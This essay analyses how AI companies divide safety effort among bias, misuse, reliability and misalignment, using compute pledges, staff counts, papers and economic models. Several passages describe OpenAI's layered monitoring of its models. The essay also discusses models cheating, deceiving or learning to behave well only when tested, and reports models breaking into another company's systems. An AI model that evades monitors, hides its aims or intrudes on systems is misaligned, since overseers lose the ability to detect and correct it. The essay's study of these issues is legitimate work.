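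Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, made a similar complaint publicly after resigning, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

OpenAI had never defined the pledge clearly. One source said the team did not know whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first with most of the rest in the final year. The share was also of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would be a smaller part of the company's total as it bought more. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units that year and doubled its computing power every year afterwards. Here is the team's share of the total if OpenAI had kept its promise in full:

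| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

By the fourth year, even the most generous version gives the team only 2.5 per cent. OpenAI could have kept its pledge while devoting a steadily smaller share to the problem. A useful pledge would have to specify the total it refers to, the period it covers, the work that counts and who will check it.

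The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five linked its worsening to the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the removal. Another source said the team had lacked computing power from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. If so, the share depended partly on one person's standing in the company, which no calculation of expected loss would include.

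When OpenAI broke up the team, it moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs inside the company. If those jobs also counted as safety, the number of safety staff might have stayed the same that week even if their work changed a great deal. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a plan that put much more emphasis on testing models then in development than on theoretical ways to make stronger future models safe.

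### The computing power that monitoring uses

OpenAI's newer figure of 20 per cent is the extra computing power that its expanded monitoring adds to the work it covers, and is unrelated to the pledge. The company introduced this monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in and early tests of Astra. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra could plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets.

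The monitoring works in stages to save computing power. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff from the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work.

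The 20 per cent is on top of the monitored work, so monitoring uses 20 units out of every 120, or about 17 per cent of the total. That is close to Stamos's figure of up to 16 per cent for the model that enforces OpenAI's safety policies. But the two systems do different jobs, and the percentages can't be added together without knowing how much of OpenAI's computing power each one covers.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its computing power it monitors. At a 20 per cent overhead, monitoring would add 2 per cent to the company's computing needs if the monitored work took a tenth of the total, and 10 per cent if it took half. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between kinds of training and testing. It told The Register that it would not pass the cost on to customers.

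OpenAI's figure of 20 per cent doesn't mean that it does more for safety than Anthropic, whose figure is 6 per cent. OpenAI's figure covers the resources used to monitor models at work, while Anthropic's covers research and excludes classifiers. A company could also devote a lot of resources to monitoring because its models are dangerous, its detectors are inefficient or it is careful.

OpenAI's monitoring is mostly for catastrophic misalignment, since it looks for signs such as unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. It also looks for data theft and destructive behaviour, so it may catch an agent that deletes files by mistake, but it is unlikely to improve a model's hiring advice. Anyone trying to divide the 20 per cent among separate risks would have to decide which risk each alert concerned.

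OpenAI gave time as well as computing power to safety. Besides putting off its largest planned run, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Days before OpenAI announced this in August, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue without a pause, according to The Next Web. Developers have rarely disclosed how much time they give to safety, and this two-week figure too covers several risks.

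### Counting safety staff

In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of staffing at the leading companies and concluded that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Second-hand accounts of the column put the number at about 373 people, or 3.4 per cent of the staff at four companies, which implies a combined workforce of about 11,000.

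Microsoft alone has reported a number as large as that. It said in 2023 that nearly 350 of its employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time, and its 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* put the number above 400. But responsible AI also covers fairness and privacy, and many of these employees had other duties. Microsoft may have counted someone who spends one day a week reviewing a product, whereas Olson was looking for people in "safety-oriented roles".

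The share of a company's staff who work on safety can vary several-fold depending on who is counted. Suppose a company with 3,000 employees has 60 researchers who work on alignment and test models for weapons knowledge, 90 people who investigate abuse of its products and 150 engineers who fix errors that could hurt users. Safety staff make up 2 per cent of the company if only the researchers count, 5 per cent with the investigators and 10 per cent with the engineers as well. The narrowest definition leaves out nearly everyone who works on reliability and makes misuse look neglected, although 90 people work on it.

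Job advertisements are easier to count than staff because companies publish them. A study for the research group Epoch AI, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), examined the jobs open at leading developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

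The study did not report a separate figure for safety, but its numbers give a rough upper limit on safety jobs in research. OpenAI had 21 open jobs for designing its own chips, which made up 3 per cent of the total, so it was advertising about 700 jobs. About 50 of those would be in research and about 200 in sales. Even if every research job had been in safety, which is almost certainly untrue, OpenAI was seeking about four times as many salespeople as safety researchers. Some safety jobs may also have been listed under engineering, security or policy.

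These figures count job advertisements, so they are better evidence of where a company plans to grow than of where its people work now. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none, and that a team with 20 open jobs could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A company with a well-staffed safety team and a new sales department would advertise mostly for salespeople.

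Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* comes closer to dividing safety work by risk. It lists four areas in which the company must prepare quickly for stronger AI: security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Alignment addresses catastrophic misalignment, and safeguards mostly address misuse. Security covers theft, sabotage and manipulation of models, so it is relevant to both risks. Bias and reliability failure have no area of their own, although other teams at Anthropic work on them. The company describes what it hopes to achieve in each area but does not say what share of its staff works on each.

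Anthropic's other public documents concentrate on goals and results. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company against five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. According to its foreword, people using Claude to defend computer systems found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. The count is useful evidence of what one kind of work against misuse achieved, but it cannot show how many people the work required or what they could have done elsewhere.

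Anthropic gave investors a different account when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the company treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reasons to reassure prospective shareholders, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of how Anthropic assigns its staff.

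News about teams is also hard to interpret, because a new unit can add to a company's count of people concerned with AI's effects while another team loses the few who know how to find hidden aims in AI models. Anthropic created a unit called the Anthropic Institute in 2026. The company said it was hiring a small analytical staff and that an economist was joining to study how AI could change economic activity. That work may help society prepare for AI, but it doesn't directly reduce any of the four risks. The Next Web mentions an Axios report of a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including the head of ethics and several senior alignment staff.

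Staff counts are also becoming less informative because AI systems now do much of the work. IT之家 reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories, had Claude investigate how the company carried out each kind, and had a separate Claude model grade the degree of automation. Since Claude was assessing its own contribution, the exact percentage deserves some caution.

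Counting only staff would greatly understate how much Anthropic supervises its AI agents, because the supervision relies mostly on computing power. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked about 1 in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000. Another system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends roughly the 50 most urgent to people. If each transcript takes a reviewer two hours, this is a week's work for fewer than three employees.

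### Published research

Papers are the only kind of evidence that outsiders can read and sort by risk themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, out of 9,439 on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

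They found that the companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing, and focused less on problems that arise in use, such as bias. They also found important gaps in research on medicine, finance, misinformation, false statements by models, and persuasive or addictive features. Their categories do not match the four risks exactly, but this is the best evidence that companies' published work has shifted from bias towards alignment.

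A falling share of papers does not necessarily mean less work. If a company publishes 10 papers on bias out of 50 in one year and 12 out of 120 a few years later, the share falls from 20 to 10 per cent even though the number of bias papers rises. A company that already knows how to test for bias may also do so routinely in its product teams without producing research new enough to publish.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published from January 2022 to July 2024. Its criteria were narrower. It counted only papers that could help prevent large-scale misuse or accidents, which excluded most work on bias.

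Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted the papers into nine categories by method instead of by risk. In three areas, they found few or no papers and doubted that companies would have much more reason to work on them in future. These areas were deliberately creating misaligned models to study, keeping many AI systems safe when they act together, and designing AI to be safe from the start. The study is more than two years old, so it is more useful as a record of what companies published before agents became common than as a guide to current gaps.

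Both studies miss research that companies don't publish. A team that finds a new way to get weapons instructions out of a model has a good reason not to publish it, while a team that finds a new measure of fairness usually has none. Counting papers therefore probably understates work on misuse compared with work on bias. Delaney, Guest and Williams partly allowed for this by considering which kinds of research companies had reason to do, as well as what they had published.

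The reports that accompany new models are a second source of published evidence, because they describe the tests a company ran even if those tests were not new. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 such reports and 183 evaluations published after a model's release, and included interviews with developers. It covered tests of social effects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions, but not tests for risks from weapons or loss of control.

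Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more widely and more rigorously. This fits with the fact that outsiders can test a model for bias through commercial access. But only the company knows where its training data came from or how it treated the people who checked harmful content, and the developers interviewed tended to give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

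The decline in reporting could mean that developers test less for bias, that they test as much but publish less, or that they rely on outsiders to do the testing. The effect on harm would differ in each case. Fewer bias tests inside the company may do little damage if outside tests are good and the developer corrects the problems they find. But if nobody inside is responsible for acting on the results, outside tests will mostly lead to papers rather than corrections.

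### What the figures can and cannot establish

Different kinds of evidence from different people suggest that severe risks have gained attention relative to bias. Published research has moved towards alignment and tests before release, OpenAI greatly increased its monitoring for misalignment in 2026, and developers' reporting on bias has declined. The evidence about reliability is much weaker, because companies treat so much of that work as ordinary product development.

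Even a complete disclosure could rank the risks in several ways. Here is an invented company that publishes everything:

| Share of the company's safety effort | Bias | Misuse | Reliability failure | Catastrophic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 15% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 28% | 20% | 50% |
| Papers | 25% | 5% | 30% | 40% |

At this company, misuse has the most staff but the fewest papers, because the people who investigate fraud and hacking publish little. Misalignment gets the most computing power, partly because its researchers need to train and monitor large models, but it ties for the fewest staff. Looking only at staff would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about the company's priorities from looking only at computing power, even though both sets of figures are accurate.

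Converting everything into money would produce a single ranking, but only of what the company spends. The better test of a division is the marginal return, and average figures can point in the wrong direction. In the original example with 100 staff, the best division leaves the same loss from every risk, yet the average person on each team achieves very different amounts:

| Risk | Staff | Loss removed by the whole team | Average per person | Removed by the last person |
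|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 23 | 68 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Misuse | 37 | 168 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Reliability failure | 31 | 118 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Catastrophic misalignment | 9 | 18 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Moving staff from misalignment to misuse would increase the total loss, because the division is already the best one. Someone who saw only the averages would make that move, because misuse staff would appear more than twice as effective as misalignment staff. The misuse team's average is high because its first members removed so much harm, and a new member would remove less.

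The number of staff on a risk is no better a guide when nobody knows how large the risk is. If nine people already work on misalignment, a tenth would remove about 1.6 points of loss if the untreated loss were 50 points, and about 160 if it were 5,000. An outsider who knew that a company had nine people on misalignment would therefore still not know whether it was right to stop there or was making a serious mistake.

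The requests a company refuses give more direct evidence of its choices at the margin. Kahn's sources described a team at OpenAI that could not try some of its ideas because managers would not give it the computing power. That does not prove OpenAI chose badly, since most teams would like more resources and the company had other uses for its chips. But a refused request is evidence of specific work that somebody thought worth doing, and people can ask a manager what the company did instead. If developers published the largest safety projects they had declined in a year, with the reason for each, outsiders would learn more about how they trade one risk against another than from the percentage of computing power that goes to safety.

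## Whether measurable harms crowd out harms that are hard to measure

When a manager refuses one team computing power, it has usually gone to another team. Suppose the bias team can show that it halved the gap in how a model treats matched applicants, while the team looking for hidden aims in models can show only a list of ideas it has tried. If the manager therefore gives the computing power to the bias team, and the other team has to drop some work, a measurable harm has crowded out one that is hard to measure.

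The argument that this happens often, and does damage, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Budgets follow evidence of results.
2. Some harms yield such evidence sooner than others.
3. Effort is limited.
4. So effort leaves the harms that yield evidence late, even when they matter more.

Safety effort is limited over a few months, but less so over several years. A bias team with good results might persuade the board to pay for 20 more people. If the developer had 100 safety staff, 10 of them working on misalignment, the share working on misalignment would fall from 10 to about 8 per cent even though nobody had left. This would be crowding out only if misalignment would otherwise have received some of the new staff.

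Moving effort towards measurable harms can also be right. A team that can test five methods soon drops the four that don't work, while a team with no test may keep using all five. Measurement then increases how much each additional person can achieve, so moving people to the team that can test its methods may prevent more harm. Safety suffers when developers move people to a team because its results are visible, even though those people would have prevented more harm where they were.

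### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of how rewards distort effort. It starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to questions on a state test to improve her own rating.

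A simple version of their model shows how this works. A worker spends x hours a week on a measured task and y hours on an unmeasured one. The employer gives a reward a for each hour's worth of measured results. The worker also cares about both tasks for their own sake, by an amount m per hour. Work gets more tiring as the hours add up, and k, a number between 0 and 1, is how much an hour on one task adds to the strain of the other. The worker chooses x and y to maximise

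ax + m(x + y) − x²/2 − y²/2 − kxy

The worker stops adding hours to a task when the next one would bring as much strain as benefit:

a + m = x + ky

m = y + kx

Solving these two equations gives

x = m/(1 + k) + a/(1 − k²)

y = m/(1 + k) − ka/(1 − k²)

The reward a raises x and lowers y. If m is 30 and k is 0.5, the worker does 20 hours of each task when there is no reward. Here is what happens as the reward grows, if an hour on the measured task prevents one point of harm:

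| Reward | Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Harm prevented if an unmeasured hour prevents 1 point | Harm prevented if an unmeasured hour prevents 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 6 | 28 | 16 | 44 | 76 |
| 12 | 36 | 12 | 48 | 72 |

The worker puts in longer weeks in both cases, but when the unmeasured task matters more, the extra hours do less good than the lost ones would have done. If an hour prevents p points of harm on the measured task and q on the unmeasured one, each unit of reward changes the total by

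(p − kq)/(1 − k²)

When k is 0.5, the reward helps only if the unmeasured task is less than twice as valuable per hour as the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward contains the same difference, p − kq. The best reward gets smaller as the measurement gets noisier, because workers dislike pay that depends on luck.

When p − kq is negative, the formula gives a penalty for good scores. A worker could avoid the penalty by doing badly on purpose, so in practice the best reward is zero, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. When one task makes the other easier, however, k is negative and a reward increases work on both. For example, a researcher who builds a tool for reading transcripts to run a scored test might later use it to look for problems that nobody has listed.

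The effect is most extreme when every task is equally tiring per hour. A worker on a fixed salary will then divide the week however the employer asks, but will spend every hour on the measured task if it earns any reward, however small. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder who hurried would skimp on care and advice, which the homeowner can't easily measure.

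A fixed wage works only if people do useful work without a bonus. That is fairly plausible for safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the job because they worry about harm from AI.

Another solution is to divide the tasks into separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer can divide many small tasks between two people, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the hardest to measure, with weak rewards and a lighter workload. Neither person can then neglect a task that is hard to measure for one that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that this part of the model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, since some, such as speed and care in the same piece of work, may be inseparable.

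Even when separate teams work on measurable and hard-to-measure harms, the head of safety is still responsible for both and divides the budget between them. If the board judges the head of safety by measured results, he or she can neglect the hard-to-measure harms by denying that team staff and computing power.

### Judging a safety team by its scores

The model applies even if a developer pays no bonuses, because promotion, praise and a larger team are also rewards. If managers judge a misuse team by how many of a fixed set of harmful requests the AI system refuses, the team can raise its score by shifting time to those requests from reading real conversations for other kinds of misuse. It can also train the system on requests very similar to those in the set, much as the Greenville teacher prepared her pupils.

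An easier way to raise the score is to make the model refuse more of everything. Suppose it gets 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful. Raising the refusal rate for harmful requests from 95 to 99 per cent stops 40 more of them. If the model also refuses an extra 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, about 50,000 people a day don't get help they should have had. A second score for harmless requests would discourage this, but the team would still have no reason to look for new kinds of misuse. Each added score gives the team a reason to do one more task, and relatively less reason to do the tasks that remain unscored.

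The model also predicts that sensible employers will avoid strong rewards where measurement is poor, so it doesn't prove that crowding out happens at AI companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that employers do this. In studies of fast-food chains, people who run a franchise keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. A developer that pays its safety researchers a salary and judges them broadly may have much less crowding out than one that ranks its teams on a chart.

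### Experiments on the pull of numbers

People may put more effort into what is quantified even when nobody is rewarded for the numbers. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Linda Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments, with about 23,000 participants in total, on what they call "quantification fixation". Participants generally chose between two options, each better than the other on one of two attributes. Some saw the first attribute as a number and the second as words, symbols or a bar, while others saw the reverse.

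In one experiment, Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of dollar signs, 51.6 per cent of participants chose Hotel Luxe. When the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars, only 33.0 per cent did. Other experiments gave similar results:

| Choice | Participants | Chose the option when its strong point was a number | Chose it when the other attribute was a number | Effect size (h) |
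|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Conference location | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
| Employee to promote | 2,000, in four groups | 44.2% | 21.8% | 0.48 |
| Worker to hire, with real pay at stake | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |
| Charity to receive a real donation, in person | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 0.31 |
| The same charities, nationally representative US sample | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 0.62 |

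The last column gives a standard measure of the difference between two percentages. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

These gaps compare two opposite presentations, so they overstate the effect of changing only one attribute to a number. The promotion experiment, in which one employee was more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay, allows a fairer comparison. When both attributes were numbers, 27.9 per cent chose the first employee, and when both were in words, 32.7 per cent did, which is not a significant difference. Making only one attribute a number moved the share by 6 to 16 percentage points from those figures, which could still decide a close vote on a budget.

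The effect seems to depend on how easy the numbers are to compare. People chose between two park projects, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Presenting benefit rather than efficiency as a number raised the share choosing the more beneficial project by 9 percentage points when the scores were easy to compare, such as 75/100, but lowered it by 6 points when they were harder to compare, such as 51/68.

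In the national sample, the effect was stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but actual skill with numbers made no difference. Managers at AI companies are presumably comfortable with numbers, so their training may not protect them. In another experiment, presenting an attribute as a number did not significantly change which attribute people called more important. A manager could sincerely say that hidden aims matter most and still choose the project with better numbers.

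This finding may not apply to a safety budget. The participants could find out how good each option was in both respects, and the experiments varied only how they learned it. A manager dividing staff between bias and misalignment has a fair estimate of the harm from bias but hardly any estimate for misalignment. That might make the manager rely more heavily on the number, or it might make them more careful. The participants also made a single choice on their own, whereas colleagues may argue over a budget for weeks. The same team ran all 21 experiments, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

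### Injury rates and refinery explosions

The closest evidence from industrial safety management comes from oil refining. On 23 March 2005, explosions and a fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, managers had concentrated on personal safety and given very little attention to process safety, which means preventing catastrophic accidents at the plant. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* describes how BP judged its safety record by counting injuries to individuals from slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Such accidents are common enough for a yearly count to be informative, but a refinery can go many years without an explosion while its equipment gets steadily more dangerous.

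The board criticised the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, for relying on the same figures and concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). OSHA had carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. The board later concluded that BP and the rig's operator, Transocean, had also concentrated on worker injury rates before the 2010 explosion at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. Insurance Journal (2012) quotes an investigator who saw an "eerie resemblance" between the two disasters.

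These cases are good evidence that a reassuring score on frequent harms can lead managers to overlook rare ones, but weaker evidence that the score diverted any money. Investigators chose the sites because they had exploded, and other companies may have tracked the same injury rates without a disaster. Better measurement might not have been enough. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP sometimes collected information that could have served as a warning about the plant but did not use it systematically.

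Public spending on health and safety does not closely follow the evidence. Among the measures that Tengs and Graham studied, the United States did not make fuller use of the more cost-effective ones, although researchers had published estimates for all of them. The EPA's priorities also followed public opinion more than its experts' rankings. Publishing estimates is therefore not enough to attract funding. Estimates probably matter more inside a company, where the people who produce them report to the people who assign the staff.

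### Every risk has measurable and unmeasurable parts

People who worry about crowding out often treat bias as the measurable harm and catastrophic misalignment as the unmeasurable one. In fact, each of the four risks has parts that are easy to score and parts that are not:

| Risk | Easier to score | Harder to score |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gaps in interview offers between matched applicants | Whether a model gives some users subtly worse advice over months of conversation |
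| Misuse | How often a model refuses known harmful requests | Whether an attacker would have failed without the model |
| Reliability failure | Error rates on questions with known answers | Wrong diagnoses that no one notices |
| Catastrophic misalignment | How often a model cheats or deceives in tests built to tempt it | Whether a model has aims that it hides from its testers |

A model's score on a misalignment benchmark can improve while the risk stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tests, and further training reduces this to 1 per cent. If the training removed the cause of the misbehaviour, the danger may also have fallen by about 90 per cent. If it taught the model to recognise tests and behave well in them, the danger is unchanged but the developer is more confident. A manager who thinks the two explanations are equally likely should expect the danger to have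 fallen by about 45 per cent, half the fall in the test results.

Measurable harms can therefore crowd out others within a single team. A misalignment team with 15 people and a benchmark may spend most of its time on the benchmark, and a bias team may audit interview offers every month but never study long conversations. The number of staff assigned to each risk would not show this. Early decisions affect this strongly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact get emphasis and how an organisation measures success. At that stage, it may not yet be clear which harms will be hard to measure.

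Measurability can still affect the balance between risks, as it does at OpenAI, which tracks a risk only if it is measurable. But OpenAI has no threshold for bias either, even though bias is the easiest of the four for outsiders to test.

### The opposite complaint

Many critics think effort is moving the other way, from present harms to a speculative catastrophe. In May 2023, AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and warns that concern about it could distract regulators, the public and researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday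 when AI poses risks today".

The complaint is that dramatic stories attract attention, catastrophe makes the more dramatic story, and effort follows attention. Calculating expected loss can also direct effort toward catastrophic risks, even without a dramatic story, because a tiny chance of extinction can be enough to justify assigning every member of staff to preventing it.

Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. A writer in Undark suggests that AI companies sacrifice far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harms their products already do. This may explain some of what companies say in public, but it is a weaker explanation for expensive actions such as OpenAI's decision to pause its largest planned training run. However, OpenAI did that after its models had broken into another company's systems, and by then the threat was no longer entirely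 hypothetical.

The trend in published work fits this complaint better than the claim that bias crowds out misalignment because it can be measured. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' research had shifted from problems such as bias towards alignment, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers were reporting less about bias. Neither study shows that concern about catastrophe caused the change. Models also became more capable over those years, which made tests of dangerous abilities more urgent. Alignment research can also make a product more useful to customers.

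Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether dramatic stories reduce public concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the risks.

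Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

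This is good evidence against a simple claim about public opinion, but it doesn't settle how a company spends its safety budget. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a manager can't assign the same ten people to both misalignment and bias. The participants also read only a few headlines once, while people at an AI company may hear about catastrophe from colleagues every day for years, and some of them joined because of it. Hoes was careful in her own summary, telling the University of Zurich that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

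Public concern may still affect budgets indirectly. If voters continue to care about bias, lawmakers and customers will probably keep some pressure on developers to work on it, much as public opinion influenced the EPA.

The Noema essay also argues that work on present harms can reduce the risk of catastrophe. When it does, developers do not have to choose between the two, but an audit of interview offers probably does not reduce that risk.

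Both complaints could be true of the same company. It might move staff from bias to misalignment because it fears catastrophe, and those staff might then spend their time on benchmarks because benchmarks give measurable results. To show that either motive changed its decisions, researchers would need to know what the company would otherwise have done. The best evidence would be records of which projects lost staff, when, and what reasons managers gave at the time.

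### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy follows from the promotion experiment, in which people made much the same choices when both attributes appeared in the same form, whether numbers or words. A developer could therefore require every team to present its case in the same format. If the bias team gives an estimate of harm prevented, the misalignment team would give one too, with a range. But a guess could then look as solid as a measurement. Chang and colleagues found that people favoured the quantified attribute whether it was given as a single figure or a range, so a wide range may not make managers as cautious as it should.

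Reserving a share of the budget protects hard-to-measure work directly. In the original example with 100 staff, the best division put 9 people on misalignment and left a total loss of 127 points. Reserving 20 places for misalignment raises the total loss to 132. If the untreated loss from misalignment is 5,000 points rather than 50, the same reservation lowers the total loss by about 1,330. Accepting 5 extra points of loss is worthwhile insurance against that possibility, provided that the 20 people do useful work. If they achieve nothing, the total loss in the original example is 164, which is worse than if the developer had disbanded the team and moved its members to the other risks.

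A protected team may drift because nobody can hold it to a result. Its members could spend years on questions that interest them, and its managers could describe any outcome as progress. Requiring a score would bring back the problem that protecting the team was meant to solve. The developer could instead have the team write down each year what it expects to learn and what would make it abandon a project, then ask researchers from outside the team to check whether it kept to that. This takes experienced people's time and may discourage projects that are hard to describe in advance.

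Separate teams keep one person from neglecting the search for a model's hidden aims in order to improve its refusal rate. But the teams may duplicate each other's tools or miss a problem that neither covers. Separation can also hurt the careers of people who work on hard-to-measure risks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker rewards and does less strenuous work. If a company promotes people for visible results, ambitious staff will want to leave the team studying hard-to-measure risks, and it will gradually lose the people it most needs.

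Indirect indicators measure the state of the safeguards when the harm is too rare to count. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP's senior executives monitor both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, generally show weaknesses before an accident, and lagging ones, such as the number of leaks, count failures that have already happened. An AI developer could record how much of its models' work it monitors, or how often its monitors catch sabotage that testers have planted.

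Such figures are useful as long as they still reflect the danger. If managers reward staff for resolving alerts within 30 minutes, staff will quickly dismiss some alerts instead of investigating them. Planted sabotage may also become easier to catch simply because the people who plant it run out of ideas. The developer would have to keep replacing its indicators, which would make it hard to compare results from year to year.

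Structured expert judgement replaces a missing measurement with estimates from several experts. They answer the same precise questions separately, give their reasons and then see how the others answered. An organiser may also test them on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This takes time from scarce specialists, and there are few questions with known answers about hidden aims in AI models. Experts may also want money for their own field, which could bias their estimates.

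Asking for numbers makes it harder for experts to slant their answers. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports two experiments, one of them with academic researchers describing findings to policymakers. When people had an incentive to persuade, they were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. They also slanted their words more than their numbers, and they persuaded their audiences. A developer that replaces its scores with verbal assessments may therefore give more staff to whichever team argues best.

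Outside reviewers have less reason to defend the company's choices. After the Texas City explosion, BP formed and paid for an independent panel at the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The panel found "material deficiencies" in safety at all five of BP's American refineries and called on the company's board to monitor their safety closely. But it reported almost two years after the explosion, and a review of an AI developer that took as long would describe models the company had already replaced.

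Outside reviewers also need access to confidential work, which takes staff time and creates some risk of leaks. They can still focus too much on what is measured, as OSHA's inspectors did when they went where injury rates were high. A developer that wants an outside view of its hard-to-measure risks should let reviewers choose some of what they examine, including work for which it has no scores.
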